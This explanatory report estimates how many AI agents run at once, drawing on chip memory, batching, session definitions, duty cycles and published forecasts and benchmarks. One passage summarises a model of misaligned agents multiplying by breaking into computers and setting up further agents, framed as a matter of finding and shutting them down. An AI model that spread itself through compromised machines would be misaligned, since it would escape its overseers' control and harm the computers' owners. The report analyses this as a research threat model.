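# Estimating how many AI agents are running at once

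## What is running when an AI agent runs

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop. The model takes an action with a software tool, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a computer's command line, receives the result, and continues towards a goal that someone has given it. Companies now use agents on a large scale, especially for programming. Economists, regulators and AI companies have reasons to ask how many agents are running at once, but nobody publishes a count.

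Secrecy is part of the explanation. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the notes to a 2025 survey of 30 agent systems, describes key aspects of how companies develop and deploy agents as "opaque". But the parties who could lift the secrecy would each reveal something different. An AI company has logs only of the requests its own models receive. The cloud firm that rents out the chips can tell how busy they are, but not necessarily what the customer is doing with them. A grid operator knows how many megawatts a building uses. These are separate parties. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity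 over time, and OpenAI gave those figures in gigawatts.

Outsiders' estimates differ enormously. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. Knowing what an agent takes up on a chip while it works helps explain how the same chips can yield such different numbers.

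### One coding agent, turn by turn

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code to fix a failing test. A program on her laptop, usually called the harness, combines her request with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. It sends all of this to the AI company's API, the interface through which software passes text to a model and gets text back. The model runs in a data centre that may be on another continent.

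There the text becomes tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word long. The model first processes all the input tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill. It then writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on everything before it, in a stage called decode. The answer might be a short command to run the test and print the error. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, and for those seconds the model does no work for this session. The harness then adds the error message to the history and sends the whole history back as a new request. The loop repeats until the model replies that it has finished or the programmer stops it.

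The best public record of this loop comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry. For *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the firm's staff routed their own Claude and Codex traffic through a proxy that recorded more than 8,000 sessions and 3.4 million requests, or about 400 requests a session. In the 393 sessions they released, the median request had 142,000 input tokens, about the length of a novel, and only 444 output tokens. The median wait between turns was 3.84 seconds. About a tenth of the waits lasted longer than a minute, probably because the agent was waiting for a person.

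These are heavy users at a single company. Quilici and colleagues argue that the pattern should still be fairly representative, because a large share of the world's agentic coding goes through Claude Code. That seems reasonable for coding, but much less so for, say, an agent that answers customers' emails.

At 35 tokens a second, a plausible minimum speed for a paying user, the model takes about 13 seconds to write 444 tokens. So in a turn with these median values, the model writes for longer than the tool runs. But if a tenth of the waits exceed a minute, those waits alone add at least six seconds to the average turn, and waits while a programmer is at lunch add much more.

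Agents can also start other agents. Around 44% of the released sessions included at least one subagent, an instance that the main agent launches with a fresh context to do part of the job. Those sessions had a median of four subagents. A typical subagent lasted a little over two minutes from its first request to its last. The main agent usually waits for a group of subagents to finish and adds their findings to its own context, though it sometimes keeps working while slower ones finish.

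### Many sessions on one copy of the model

These agents are not each a separate copy of the model, and assuming that they are leads to wrong estimates.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has about a trillion of them, and at half a byte each they fill 500 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes serving this model from one GB200 rack, a cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips wired to act as a single machine. To write one token, the chips have to move the weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so moving the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Once the weights are there, the chips can also use them to write the next token of many other sessions in little extra time. Operators therefore group sessions and advance them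 in step, which is called batching.

How much this saves is clear from Epoch AI's formula. Let *B* be the number of users in the batch, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The time to finish the batch, in milliseconds, is the larger of two quantities:

*t* = max(869 + 0.5*B*, 1.5*B*)

The first quantity is the time spent moving data, which is 869 milliseconds to fetch the weights a thousand times, plus half a millisecond per user for that user's own data. The second is the time spent on arithmetic. The batch takes about 870 milliseconds with one user and 919 with a hundred, so the rack produces a hundred times as much text in about 6% more time. The two times are equal at 869 users. Beyond that point arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding users slows everyone down without increasing the rack's total output.

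When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs, it found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. This reduced the estimated output of a rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Even at that rate, one stored copy of a model serves hundreds of sessions at once.

People in the field often speak of "copies" of a model. *Counting AGIs*, an essay from November 2024, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson on how many copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel if each produced ten words a second. He was counting streams of text, which would far outnumber the stored copies of the model. A stream might belong to an agent, a chatbot or a subagent that finishes within two minutes. The more exact word is "instance", which means one running session of a model with its own context.

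A chip also has no fixed number of agents it can run. SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Concurrency* defines the term as the number of requests a system is serving at the same time, and explains that serving more requests usually produces more text overall but slows each request. An operator can therefore run more agents by letting each one run more slowly. For this reason, Epoch AI had to set a minimum speed (the 35 tokens a second used above) before it could make its calculation.

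### Why long sessions fill memory

Batching shares out the cost of the weights. It does nothing for the part of memory that belongs to each session alone.

During prefill, the model computes numbers called keys and values for every token, which it uses whenever it generates a later token. The system stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them each time. The cache grows with every token of context. For Kimi K2.6, it takes up 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a session at the *AgentX* median of 142,000 tokens needs about 5 gigabytes, and a million-token session needs 35. Kimi's designers compressed this cache heavily, so a model with an older design would need more. Nobody outside the companies knows the figure for the leading closed models.

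Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, call the memory that one request needs its capacity footprint. The footprint is the session's own KV cache plus its share of the weights, which is the size of the weights divided by the number of sessions in the batch. With 869 short sessions on the rack described above, each session's share of the weights is about 0.58 gigabytes, twice the size of its cache. For a coding agent in mid-task, the cache is nearly all of the footprint. Zhao and Liu put the context of a coding agent at up to 300,000 tokens, with some cases past a million. They describe machines whose memory is too full to fit another session, which leaves both the arithmetic circuits and the memory channels underused.

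Long contexts also require more arithmetic. In Epoch AI's calculation, the largest useful batch size falls from 869 users to 130 when the input grows from 8,000 tokens to 25,000. But the calculation assumes the model processes every request from scratch. A coding agent mostly resends text that the model has already processed, and an operator who has kept the KV cache can avoid processing it again.

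Quilici and colleagues replayed 384 concurrent sessions against eight Nvidia B300 chips serving DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open model, and 91% of the input was already cached in the chips' memory. The cache had room for about 43 million tokens, or 112,000 per session, and the sessions nearly filled it. Eight B200 chips have two thirds as much memory, but their cache had room for only about half as many tokens, 22 million, because the model's weights take up the same space on either machine. With 196 sessions running on the B200 chips, only 73% of the input was cached in the chips' memory, and the system fetched most of the rest from the server's slower, ordinary memory.

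While an agent waits for a tool, its KV cache stays in memory for a few seconds as the chips work on other sessions. If the wait is longer, the operator may move the cache to cheaper memory or delete it. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes by default. Once the cache is deleted, only the text history held by the harness remains, and the model has to read it all again at the next request. The session is still open, but no AI chip holds any of its data, and definitions of a "running" agent differ on whether to count it.

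### Chips, and the units for counting them

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The main examples, listed in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell families, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Its most expensive component is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the weights and the KV caches. Almost all HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

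Because chips vary so much, analysts convert a mixed stock into an equivalent number of one standard chip, usually Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Epoch AI calculates a chip's value in H100-equivalents by dividing its specified 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. This measures arithmetic, which is often the wrong thing to measure for agents. The H200, for instance, counts as one H100-equivalent because it matches the H100 in arithmetic, but Epoch AI lists it with 76% more memory, which leaves room for many more long sessions. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times over the year in which inference capacity grew 4.6 times. Anyone who scaled up an old agent count in line with H100-equivalents would have missed more than half of the growth. Li and Bye avoid this problem by converting shipments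 of HBM into GB300-equivalents, named after a newer Nvidia chip with about 288 gigabytes of memory.

Many of these chips are not running agents or serving anyone. Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly adjusting them against enormous quantities of data. Inference is running the finished model, and everything an agent does is inference. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* shows that developers use their chips for training, inference and research. A chip used for training this week supports no agents during that time, although it could next week.

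### Capacity and activity

Estimates of the number of AI agents can be of either capacity or activity. A capacity estimate gives the number of agents that a stock of hardware could run, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the number of sessions each could serve. An activity estimate gives the number actually running, inferred from usage records such as tokens processed or requests received.

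Li and Bye's figures are capacity estimates, which assume that every chip produced over the period runs agents continuously. Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could keep some of the hardware offline for a time. The estimate jumps to 1.9 billion when the calculation uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less hardware per session, so the increase doesn't depend on more agents actually running.

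Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* compares supply and demand in tokens instead of agents. Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, depending on context length. It put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, using rough proxies that included an extrapolation from the heaviest corporate users to software engineers worldwide. The ranges overlap, so although the chips could produce far more than enough tokens with short contexts, their capacity may already have been too low for the long contexts typical of agents.

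Computing capacity sets an upper limit on token production, provided the estimate covers all the chips and gets the model right. It does not strictly limit the number of agents, because a session waiting for a person need not occupy a chip, so an operator can have many more sessions open than the hardware could advance at the same time.

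## What counts as one agent, and when it counts as running

Suppose the programmer's coding agent makes 400 requests to the model and starts four subagents while fixing the failing test. She is using one product, Claude Code, through one account, and her laptop runs one process, the harness. The AI company logs 400 API calls. There is one session if only the main agent's conversation counts, or five if the subagents' conversations count too. Anyone who thinks of the main agent and its subagents as a single system will count one agent.

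Each of these is reasonable to count for some purpose. Published figures for the number of AI agents range from 30 to several trillion, mostly because they use different units.

### Products and accounts

The figure of 30 is a count of products from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which selected them from 95 candidates. Each product had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion, and had to be public, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills. These rules exclude agents that companies use only internally, as well as coding-only tools such as GitHub Copilot.

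Many of the entries each cover a large number of agents. Thirteen are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, that let customers build their own agents, and each platform is one entry. Staufer and colleagues wanted to compare what developers disclose about their products, especially about safety, and a list of products suits that purpose. But the total would still be 30 if people used every product ten times as much.

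Accounts are easier to count than products, but also much easier to inflate. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz then found the site's database exposed on the internet. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, about 17,000 people owned all of those agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop, and the site could not check whether an account belonged to an AI or to a person with a script. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz had told his own agent to register a million users. The site's total that week was about 1.6 million, so if it included Nagli's accounts, one agent had created most of the accounts on the site.

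### Software objects

Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites, also sells a platform for building agents. Its documentation page *Limits* gives the maximum number of concurrent running agents per customer account as "Tens of millions+". Ten customers at that limit would together have about as many agents as Li and Bye estimated for the most capable models running on three years' production of AI chips.

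This is possible because a Cloudflare agent is a software object, a small program with its own name and stored data. The AI model, if there is one, runs separately. Each object may use 30 seconds of processor time per incoming message, but there is no limit on how long it can wait for a model's reply. Cloudflare suggests creating one agent "per user, per session, per game room", and the first sample agent in its introduction is a counter, which needs no AI model. Most of these objects are asleep most of the time. Pai and Reznykova's *Project Think*, which presents the company's newer tools, notes that a hibernating agent uses no computing power. Creating another one therefore costs practically nothing.

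On other platforms, an "agent" is a saved configuration rather than a running program. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, part of the documentation for its hosted agent service, uses the word for a configuration that specifies a model, standing instructions and a set of tools. Customers start sessions from this configuration, so one saved agent might have a thousand sessions in progress, or none.

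### Where the billions come from

The best-known forecasts are from IDC, a market research firm. When Microsoft (2025) launched Agent 365, a product for tracking companies' agents, it cited an IDC prediction of 1.3 billion agents by 2028. Microsoft had sponsored that study, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI*. A month later, IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) used a new model to forecast a lower number for a later year, just over 1 billion agents by 2029. This would be 40 times the number in 2025, which implies about 25 million agents that year. A Chinese-language IDC article forecasts 2.2 billion "digital employees".

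*Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) breaks down the new forecast of "actively deployed" agents into four types. In-application agents are features inside other software, standalone agents are products in their own right, custom-configured agents are assembled by office staff with little or no code, and bespoke agents are written from scratch by developers. In-application agents are currently the most widely adopted. The forecast counts agents active per day, so it is more like an app's number of daily users than a number of agents running at once.

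The forecast's other figures suggest that each of these agents does very little. IDC expects 217 billion actions and 3.7 trillion tokens a day, or about 217 actions and 3,700 tokens per agent. That daily total is less than 3% of the tokens a coding agent in SemiAnalysis' data typically sends in one request. Even if all 3,700 tokens were output, a model writing 35 tokens a second would produce them in 106 seconds. At that rate, a billion agents with their work spread evenly over the day would have only about 1.2 million streams of text running at once. The forecast also implies about 17 tokens per action, which is barely a sentence. Either most of the actions are trivial or IDC is not counting tokens in the usual way.

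The trillions come from a paper about network traffic. Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure*, forecast 50 to 100 billion agents in 2026 and 2 to 5 trillion by 2036. They include chatbots, AI components embedded in devices, and microservices, the small programs that together make up a large online service. Their basic model multiplies the number of devices connected to the internet by a number of agents per device. With *t* as the number of years after 2026, the number of agents in billions is

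*A*(*t*) = (25 × 1.05^*t*) × (2 × 50^(*t*/10))

The first bracket is the number of devices, which grows by 5% a year. The second is the number of agents per device, which rises from 2 to 100 over the decade. Multiplying them gives 50 billion agents at the start and about 4.1 trillion at the end. Most of that growth comes from the assumed fiftyfold rise in agents per device, since the number of devices grows only 1.6-fold. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues attribute the rise in agents per device to "emerging trends" and don't base it on any count. They also tried two models in which growth levels off, but they fixed the ceiling in advance at 5 trillion agents. These figures may help with planning networks, but they are almost no use for estimating how many sessions of a large AI model are running.

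Economists have used people as the unit. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which simulates the Chinese and American economies, sets a starting number of AI agents for each country. For China, it multiplies 230 million generative AI users by 65%, the share of survey respondents whose organizations regularly used the technology, to get 149.5 million agents. For the United States, it takes 28% of 159 million workers to get 44.5 million. On this measure, a clerk who asks a chatbot for one summary a week and a programmer with ten coding sessions open each count as one agent.

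### Requests, sessions and whole systems

An estimate based on chips, usage records or electricity needs a unit that corresponds to work done by a model. The smallest candidate is the API call, but a session contains many calls. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding agents' logs, attributes this to frequent tool use, which splits the model's writing into short pieces. At 400 requests per session, counting each of a day's API calls as an agent would overstate the number of agents by a factor of 400. Counting only the calls in progress at one instant gives too low a number, because it misses every agent whose tool is running then.

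Counting processes, the running programs that an operating system tracks, is not much better, because one harness can manage several subagents and a single agent can start many short-lived programs. Pai and Reznykova describe a system that can start a new, isolated program for every request, run one piece of code in it and then discard it.

Li and Bye define an agent as "one continuously running session" of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. This definition suits estimates based on hardware, because each session needs its own KV cache. But it is strict, since an agent running continuously works through the night and never stops to wait for a person to answer a question.

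*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) presents a mathematical model of whether a population of misaligned agents could grow by breaking into computers and setting up more agents. It counts the population as "active AI systems, not as machines, processes, or API calls". To be a member, a system has to be able to help add further members. Copying a model's weights to another computer or restarting a system therefore increases the count only if it results in an additional active system. The reasoning comes partly from research on botnets, networks of hijacked computers, where a machine that is merely infected matters less than one connected to the network's controllers.

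By this definition, a controller and its internal subagents are one unit "when they act as one system". That makes sense if the aim is to count the independent groups of agents to find and shut down, but deciding whether agents act as one system takes a good deal of judgement. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI recently deployed about 10,000 concurrent agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the mathematics of fluids. If one controller directed them all, the definition might reduce the 10,000 to one, even though OpenAI would have needed just as many chips.

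### Testing the definitions

If a main agent on Anthropic's hosted service has 20 subagents, each subagent has its own thread with a separate history, and all the threads belong to one session. The job is therefore one session in Anthropic's terms, 21 instances if every separate context counts, and one unit for Crawley and Tanaka.

A count of threads can include idle agents, because a subagent's thread stays available for follow-up questions after the subagent has reported. Some of the 20 may therefore have nothing to do. Anthropic's limit of 25 subagent threads at a time includes idle ones, but not the threads of a "dynamic workflow", a program that the main agent writes to run many other agents in the background. Anthropic's *Session operations* warns developers that the main session may have the status "idle" while that program runs. A regulator who looked only at the status of main sessions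 could record no running agents when there were dozens.

A developer might also have 100 agents attempt the same task and keep only the best result. All 100 used chips and electricity, so an estimate based on either has to include them, but the developer received only one piece of work. It seems better to count all 100 agents and correct for the discarded results later, when converting agents into an amount of labour. Otherwise the count would omit 99% of the computing because of a choice made after the agents had finished.

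When a long task makes a session's history too long, the harness can have the model summarize the older messages and continue from the summary, a technique called compaction. It seems natural to count this as one agent throughout, because the goal stays the same and there are never two agents at once. Crawley and Tanaka's rule about restarts gives the same result. An analyst with only the request logs might count a new session, because the text sent to the model has a different beginning, as it would in a new conversation. Doing so would inflate the number of sessions per day but not the number in progress at any one moment.

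An agent that changes models midway causes a similar difficulty. Anthropic does not allow this within a session on its hosted service, but the Cloudflare tools that Pai and Reznykova describe let a developer switch to a cheaper model for later turns. If the models come from two companies and both serve the agent on the same day, adding the companies' daily totals counts it twice. Adding the number of agents each company was serving at noon avoids this double counting.

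### Generating, waiting and dormant

Some of the disagreement is about when an agent counts as running. An agent is generating when the model is reading or writing text for it. It is waiting when it is partway through a task and needs something before its next turn, such as a tool's output, a subagent's findings or a quick answer from a person. It is dormant when only its saved history remains and nothing will happen until a message, a person or a timer restarts it.

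Companies' own status labels do not match these states very well. A session on Anthropic's service is "running" while it executes a task and "idle" both while it waits for input, including permission to use a tool, and after it has finished its work. The screen where Claude Code users follow their background sessions is more informative because it separates sessions that are running from those that need input and those that are done, according to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*.

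The share of a session that an agent spends generating is its duty cycle. If *G* agents are generating on average and their duty cycle is *d*, the number of sessions open is

*N* = *G* / *d*

If 1,000 agents are generating at once, there are 1,250 open sessions at a duty cycle of 80% and 20,000 at 5%. The number of open sessions therefore depends heavily on the duty cycle, for which published measurements vary widely.

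*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports measurements from standard test tasks, where the model accounted for 71% to 98% of the running time and tools for the rest. The highest figures were for a set of data analysis problems. These tests run without interruptions or waits for a user. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines 24 hours of records from three agents in real use, covering 35,037 sessions of a coding agent, 141,376 of a search agent and 2,386 of a general assistant. These sessions spent far more time idle, with their state saved, than executing. The two findings are compatible because the model runs for most of the time an agent is working, but most open sessions are idle.

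SemiAnalysis' coding sessions are somewhere in between. In the median turn, the agent writes for about 13 seconds and waits for about 4, which gives a duty cycle of roughly 77%. Including the waits of more than a minute would bring it below 70%, and including the longest pauses would lower it further.

Hardware tests tend to assume that agents hardly ever stop. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test of how many agents an AI system can serve and how fast. Every simulated agent stays active throughout each phase, and the simulated tools take about a second at the median and never more than five. A system that can keep up with 100 of these agents could probably serve more than 100 sessions of ordinary programmers, who stop to read and think. But the average input in the test is about 27,000 tokens, less than a fifth of SemiAnalysis' median, and longer contexts would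 leave room for fewer sessions. AI companies could answer much of this from their own records. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, the company logs active time and token counts for every session on its hosted service.

Suppose an agent asks at 6 p.m. for permission to delete some files, and the programmer replies at 9 the next morning. The task was unfinished all night, so in one sense the agent was running for 15 hours. But with Anthropic's default settings, the session's KV cache would have expired by 6:05 p.m. Counting such sessions as running would make the total depend on how promptly people answer messages. A five-minute cutoff avoids this, and an AI company can apply it to its request logs without knowing why an agent has stopped. However, the cutoff also excludes an agent that is waiting half an hour for a test to finish, even though its task hasn't been abandoned.

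An agent that wakes every hour to check a mailbox for 36 seconds is active 1% of the time and contributes 0.01 to the average number running. Pai and Reznykova use the same percentage to show what hibernation saves. Of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, about 100 are active at any moment, though a company's register would list all 10,000.

### Peak and average

The figure of 100 is an average, and whether it is also typical depends on when the agents wake. If they wake at unrelated times, the number active at once has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, and will rarely be above 130. If their owners set them all to wake exactly on the hour, the average is still 100, but all 10,000 run together for 36 seconds and none run for the rest of the hour.

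Office hours cause a milder version of the same effect. Suppose a company uses 12,000 agents a day, each for two hours, all within an eight-hour working day. That is 24,000 agent-hours, so an average of 1,000 agents are running over the full 24 hours. The average during the working day is 3,000, and the peak is at least 3,000. A measure of daily active agents, like IDC's, would give 12,000. The company needs enough computing capacity for the peak, unless it lets agents slow down or queue. The amount of work the agents do depends on the average.

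Li and Bye don't have to distinguish peak from average, since the two are the same for an agent that runs nonstop. The distinction does matter for a forecast by Pai and Reznykova, who write that if 100 million knowledge workers each had an AI assistant, "even modest concurrency" would require capacity for tens of millions of simultaneous sessions. That is right only if at least a tenth of the workers, and more likely a fifth or more, have a session in progress at the busiest time. This is plausible in the middle of a working day but not as an average that includes nights and weekends.

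From here on, an agent means a session in progress, with its own context, that is either generating or has been waiting for less than five minutes. Dormant agents do not count. Numbers are averages over whole days unless labeled as peaks. Each subagent counts as a separate agent, so if the programmer's coding agent has four subagents at work, there are five concurrent agents, four of which are subagents.

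## How many agents the world's AI chips could run

To find how many agents a stock of chips could run, an analyst divides the capacity available for inference by the capacity that one agent needs. Published figures usually give the number of agents per chip, which turns the division into a multiplication:

*N* = *H* × *s* × *a*

Here *H* is the number of chips, *s* is the share of them running agents instead of training models or doing other work, and *a* is the number of agents one chip can serve at an acceptable speed. Outsiders can estimate *H* fairly well for past years because chip companies report their revenue every quarter. The value of *a* is much less certain, with estimates running from about one to well over a hundred, depending on the model, the length of the sessions and the speed users will accept.

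### Reusing the chips that trained the model

Early estimates were based on the computing power used to train a model, not on a count of the world's chips. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training could use the same chips to run many copies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in 2024 and expected millions of instances by about 2027.

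The arithmetic is short. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust each weight. So in the time that training took, the same chips could generate about three times as many tokens as the training data contained. If the data had *D* tokens, training lasted *T* seconds and each copy writes *v* tokens a second, the number of copies is

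*N* = 3*D* / (*T* × *v*)

The model's size doesn't affect the estimate, because a larger model takes proportionally more computation both to train and to run. If training used 13 trillion tokens and lasted 100 days, which is close to unconfirmed reports about GPT-4, the same chips could then generate about 4.5 million tokens a second. Ten words a second is about 13 tokens, so the chips could run roughly 340,000 copies at that speed. Tom Davidson estimated 300,000 copies for GPT-4 at the same speed.

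The weak premise is that the company would use only the chips it trained on. If its AI could do a remote worker's job, the company would have good reason to rent every chip it could get, and the world's supply would set the limit. But its rivals would bid for the same chips, and a government might restrict access to them on security grounds. The size of one training cluster may be a fair guess at what a single company could control, but it is little help in estimating how many agents the world's chips could run.

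The formula also assumes that generating text uses the chips as efficiently as training does. In training, the chips process long passages in parallel, whereas an agent generates its reply one token at a time. Batching recovers most of the lost efficiency when sessions are short, but not when they are long.

The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, estimates how many AI copies a company could run on a share of its total computing power, rather than on a single training cluster. It forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That would take 6% of the company's computing power, mostly on chips specialized for inference.

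In the forecast, fifty times human speed means 500 words a second, so the million copies would write about 670 million tokens a second. At ten words a second, it would take 50 million copies to write the same amount. A count of copies therefore means almost nothing unless the speed is also given. The forecast also depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency before the end of 2027. It describes a future model on future chips, so nobody could check it against an existing machine when it was published.

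Another early approach was to divide computing power by an estimate of the human brain's. Epoch AI tried this for OpenAI, assuming 10^15 operations a second per brain, and got about 100,000 digital workers, roughly 500 times fewer than its preferred method gave.

### Why operations per second mislead

All of these calculations measure capacity by how much arithmetic the chips can do, which can make estimates of the number of agents wrong by a factor of hundreds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has about 1.6 trillion weights, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, whose weights are divided into many groups, and only a few groups are used for any given token. About 49 billion weights are active at a time, and each takes two operations, so writing a token takes about 98 billion operations.

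SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Dividing that speed by the number of operations needed per token gives about 20,000 tokens a second, which would be enough for 670 agents at 30 tokens a second each. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed and more memory, but it served only 1.4 agents in the best-known test of how many agents a chip can serve.

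Some of that gap comes from the computation needed to read input, which the calculation leaves out, but most of it comes from memory and the links between chips.

The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro fill about 800 gigabytes at half a byte each. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so it cannot hold the model. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes, which leaves around 330 gigabytes for all sessions, or 41 gigabytes per chip. A GB300 rack has 72 chips with 288 gigabytes each, or almost 21,000 gigabytes in total. One copy of the weights takes up 4% of that and leaves 277 gigabytes per chip for sessions, nearly seven times as much as on the H200 server.

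A modest increase in memory can therefore have a large effect. The GB300 has 1.5 times the memory of its predecessor, the GB200. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that it delivered up to 2.83 times the throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to SemiAnalysis, the model's weights left so little memory free on the GB200 that operators had to process input in smaller batches, so the chips that write the output ran short of work. Memory isn't the only difference between the two chips, but it seems to account for much of the gain.

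Bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data out of its memory, sets a separate limit. Batching doesn't reduce KV cache reads, because the chip has to read each session's cache separately for every token it writes in that session. Kimi K2.6 needs a 5-gigabyte cache for a 142,000-token session, so writing 30 tokens a second requires reading 150 gigabytes a second. An H100 can move at most 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough for 22 such sessions in theory. At the 30% of rated memory speed that Epoch AI found in practice, it could keep up with about seven. Both estimates leave out the bandwidth needed to read the model's weights.

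The links between chips matter because a large mixture-of-experts model has to be spread over many chips. Each token's data then travels many times to the chips that hold the weights it needs and back. Fast links connect H100s in groups of eight, and they connect all 72 chips in a GB300 rack. Data moving between groups or racks uses a much slower network.

### Replaying coding sessions on real hardware

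A chip's specifications are a poor guide to how many agents it can run, so it is better to run more and more agents on it until it can't keep up. Older hardware tests didn't help much with this because they sent fixed-length requests with no history and usually switched off shortcuts that operators rely on, such as reusing a stored KV cache.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test built around agents. The firm had open models fix problems in public code repositories, recorded the sessions, which could last up to 200 turns, and replayed them against each machine. The test allows the usual shortcuts, including speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Artificial Analysis checks the output's accuracy so that vendors cannot raise their scores by making the model worse.

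To find a machine's limit, Artificial Analysis doubled the number of agents until the service became too slow, then narrowed down the highest number that still met the standard. According to Nvidia, the easiest standard for DeepSeek V4 Pro required at least three quarters of requests to run at 30 tokens a second or faster, and 95% to produce their first token within ten seconds. The launch article from Artificial Analysis gives the lowest required speed as 20 tokens a second, but Nvidia labels its own results as being for 30, so 30 is the speed that applies to them.

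At that speed, Nvidia reports 57.5 concurrent agents per chip on a GB300 rack and 1.4 per chip on H200s. A full rack would therefore serve about 4,100 agents, and a server with eight H200s about 11.

The ratio between the two chips is 41, which probably exaggerates the hardware difference. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s in-house and warns that they may therefore have more room for improvement. Nvidia also had little reason to spend time improving its older chips' results. The H200 would be far better suited to a smaller model, and tuning seems unlikely to close most of the gap because the chip has so little memory left after loading this one.

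The number of agents a system can run depends heavily on how fast each one needs to be. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes November results from the industry body MLCommons for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the GB300. With five requests at a time, the system gave each user about 161 tokens a second. With 1,536 requests, each user got 32, so the system handled about 300 times as many requests at a fifth of the speed. Replies also took longer to begin, with the slowest tenth of requests taking more than nine seconds to produce a first token, compared with about 0.2 seconds on the lightly loaded system.

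Perhaps for this reason, Artificial Analysis no longer measures a single maximum. It now tests each system at a fixed set of loads and publishes the whole curve of total output against speed per user.

AgentX, the test from SemiAnalysis, replays the firm's own Claude and Codex sessions, which are much longer than those in AA-AgentPerf. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that inputs to DeepSeek V4 models had a median of 88,000 tokens, and that one in ten was above 272,000. Inputs in AA-AgentPerf average about 27,000 tokens and are never longer than 131,000. Longer sessions should mean fewer agents per chip, but the results are closer than one might expect. Quilici and colleagues replayed 384 sessions on eight B300 chips, or 48 per chip, and 196 on eight B200s, or about 25 per chip. A B300 has the same amount of memory as a GB300, so 57.5 agents per chip does not look far too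 high. The comparison is loose, though, because SemiAnalysis reports results over a range of speeds and does not require a minimum of 30 tokens a second.

Software can change these numbers within days. SemiAnalysis found that AMD's MI355X chip matched Nvidia's B200 on one measure of value for money when running DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the same week, an update to the open-source program serving the model on the B200 changed the ranking. Artificial Analysis saw the best settings for this model improve almost daily after its release. A figure for agents per chip is out of date within months, and by then it is usually too low.

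### From memory shipments to a number of agents

Li and Bye used measurements like these to estimate how many agents the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run. They started with forecasts of high-bandwidth memory shipments, reasoning that this memory is the scarcest component of an AI chip and so limits how many chips of any brand the industry can make. They divided the forecast by the memory in one GB300 to get the supply in GB300-equivalents, then multiplied that by the number of agents per chip.

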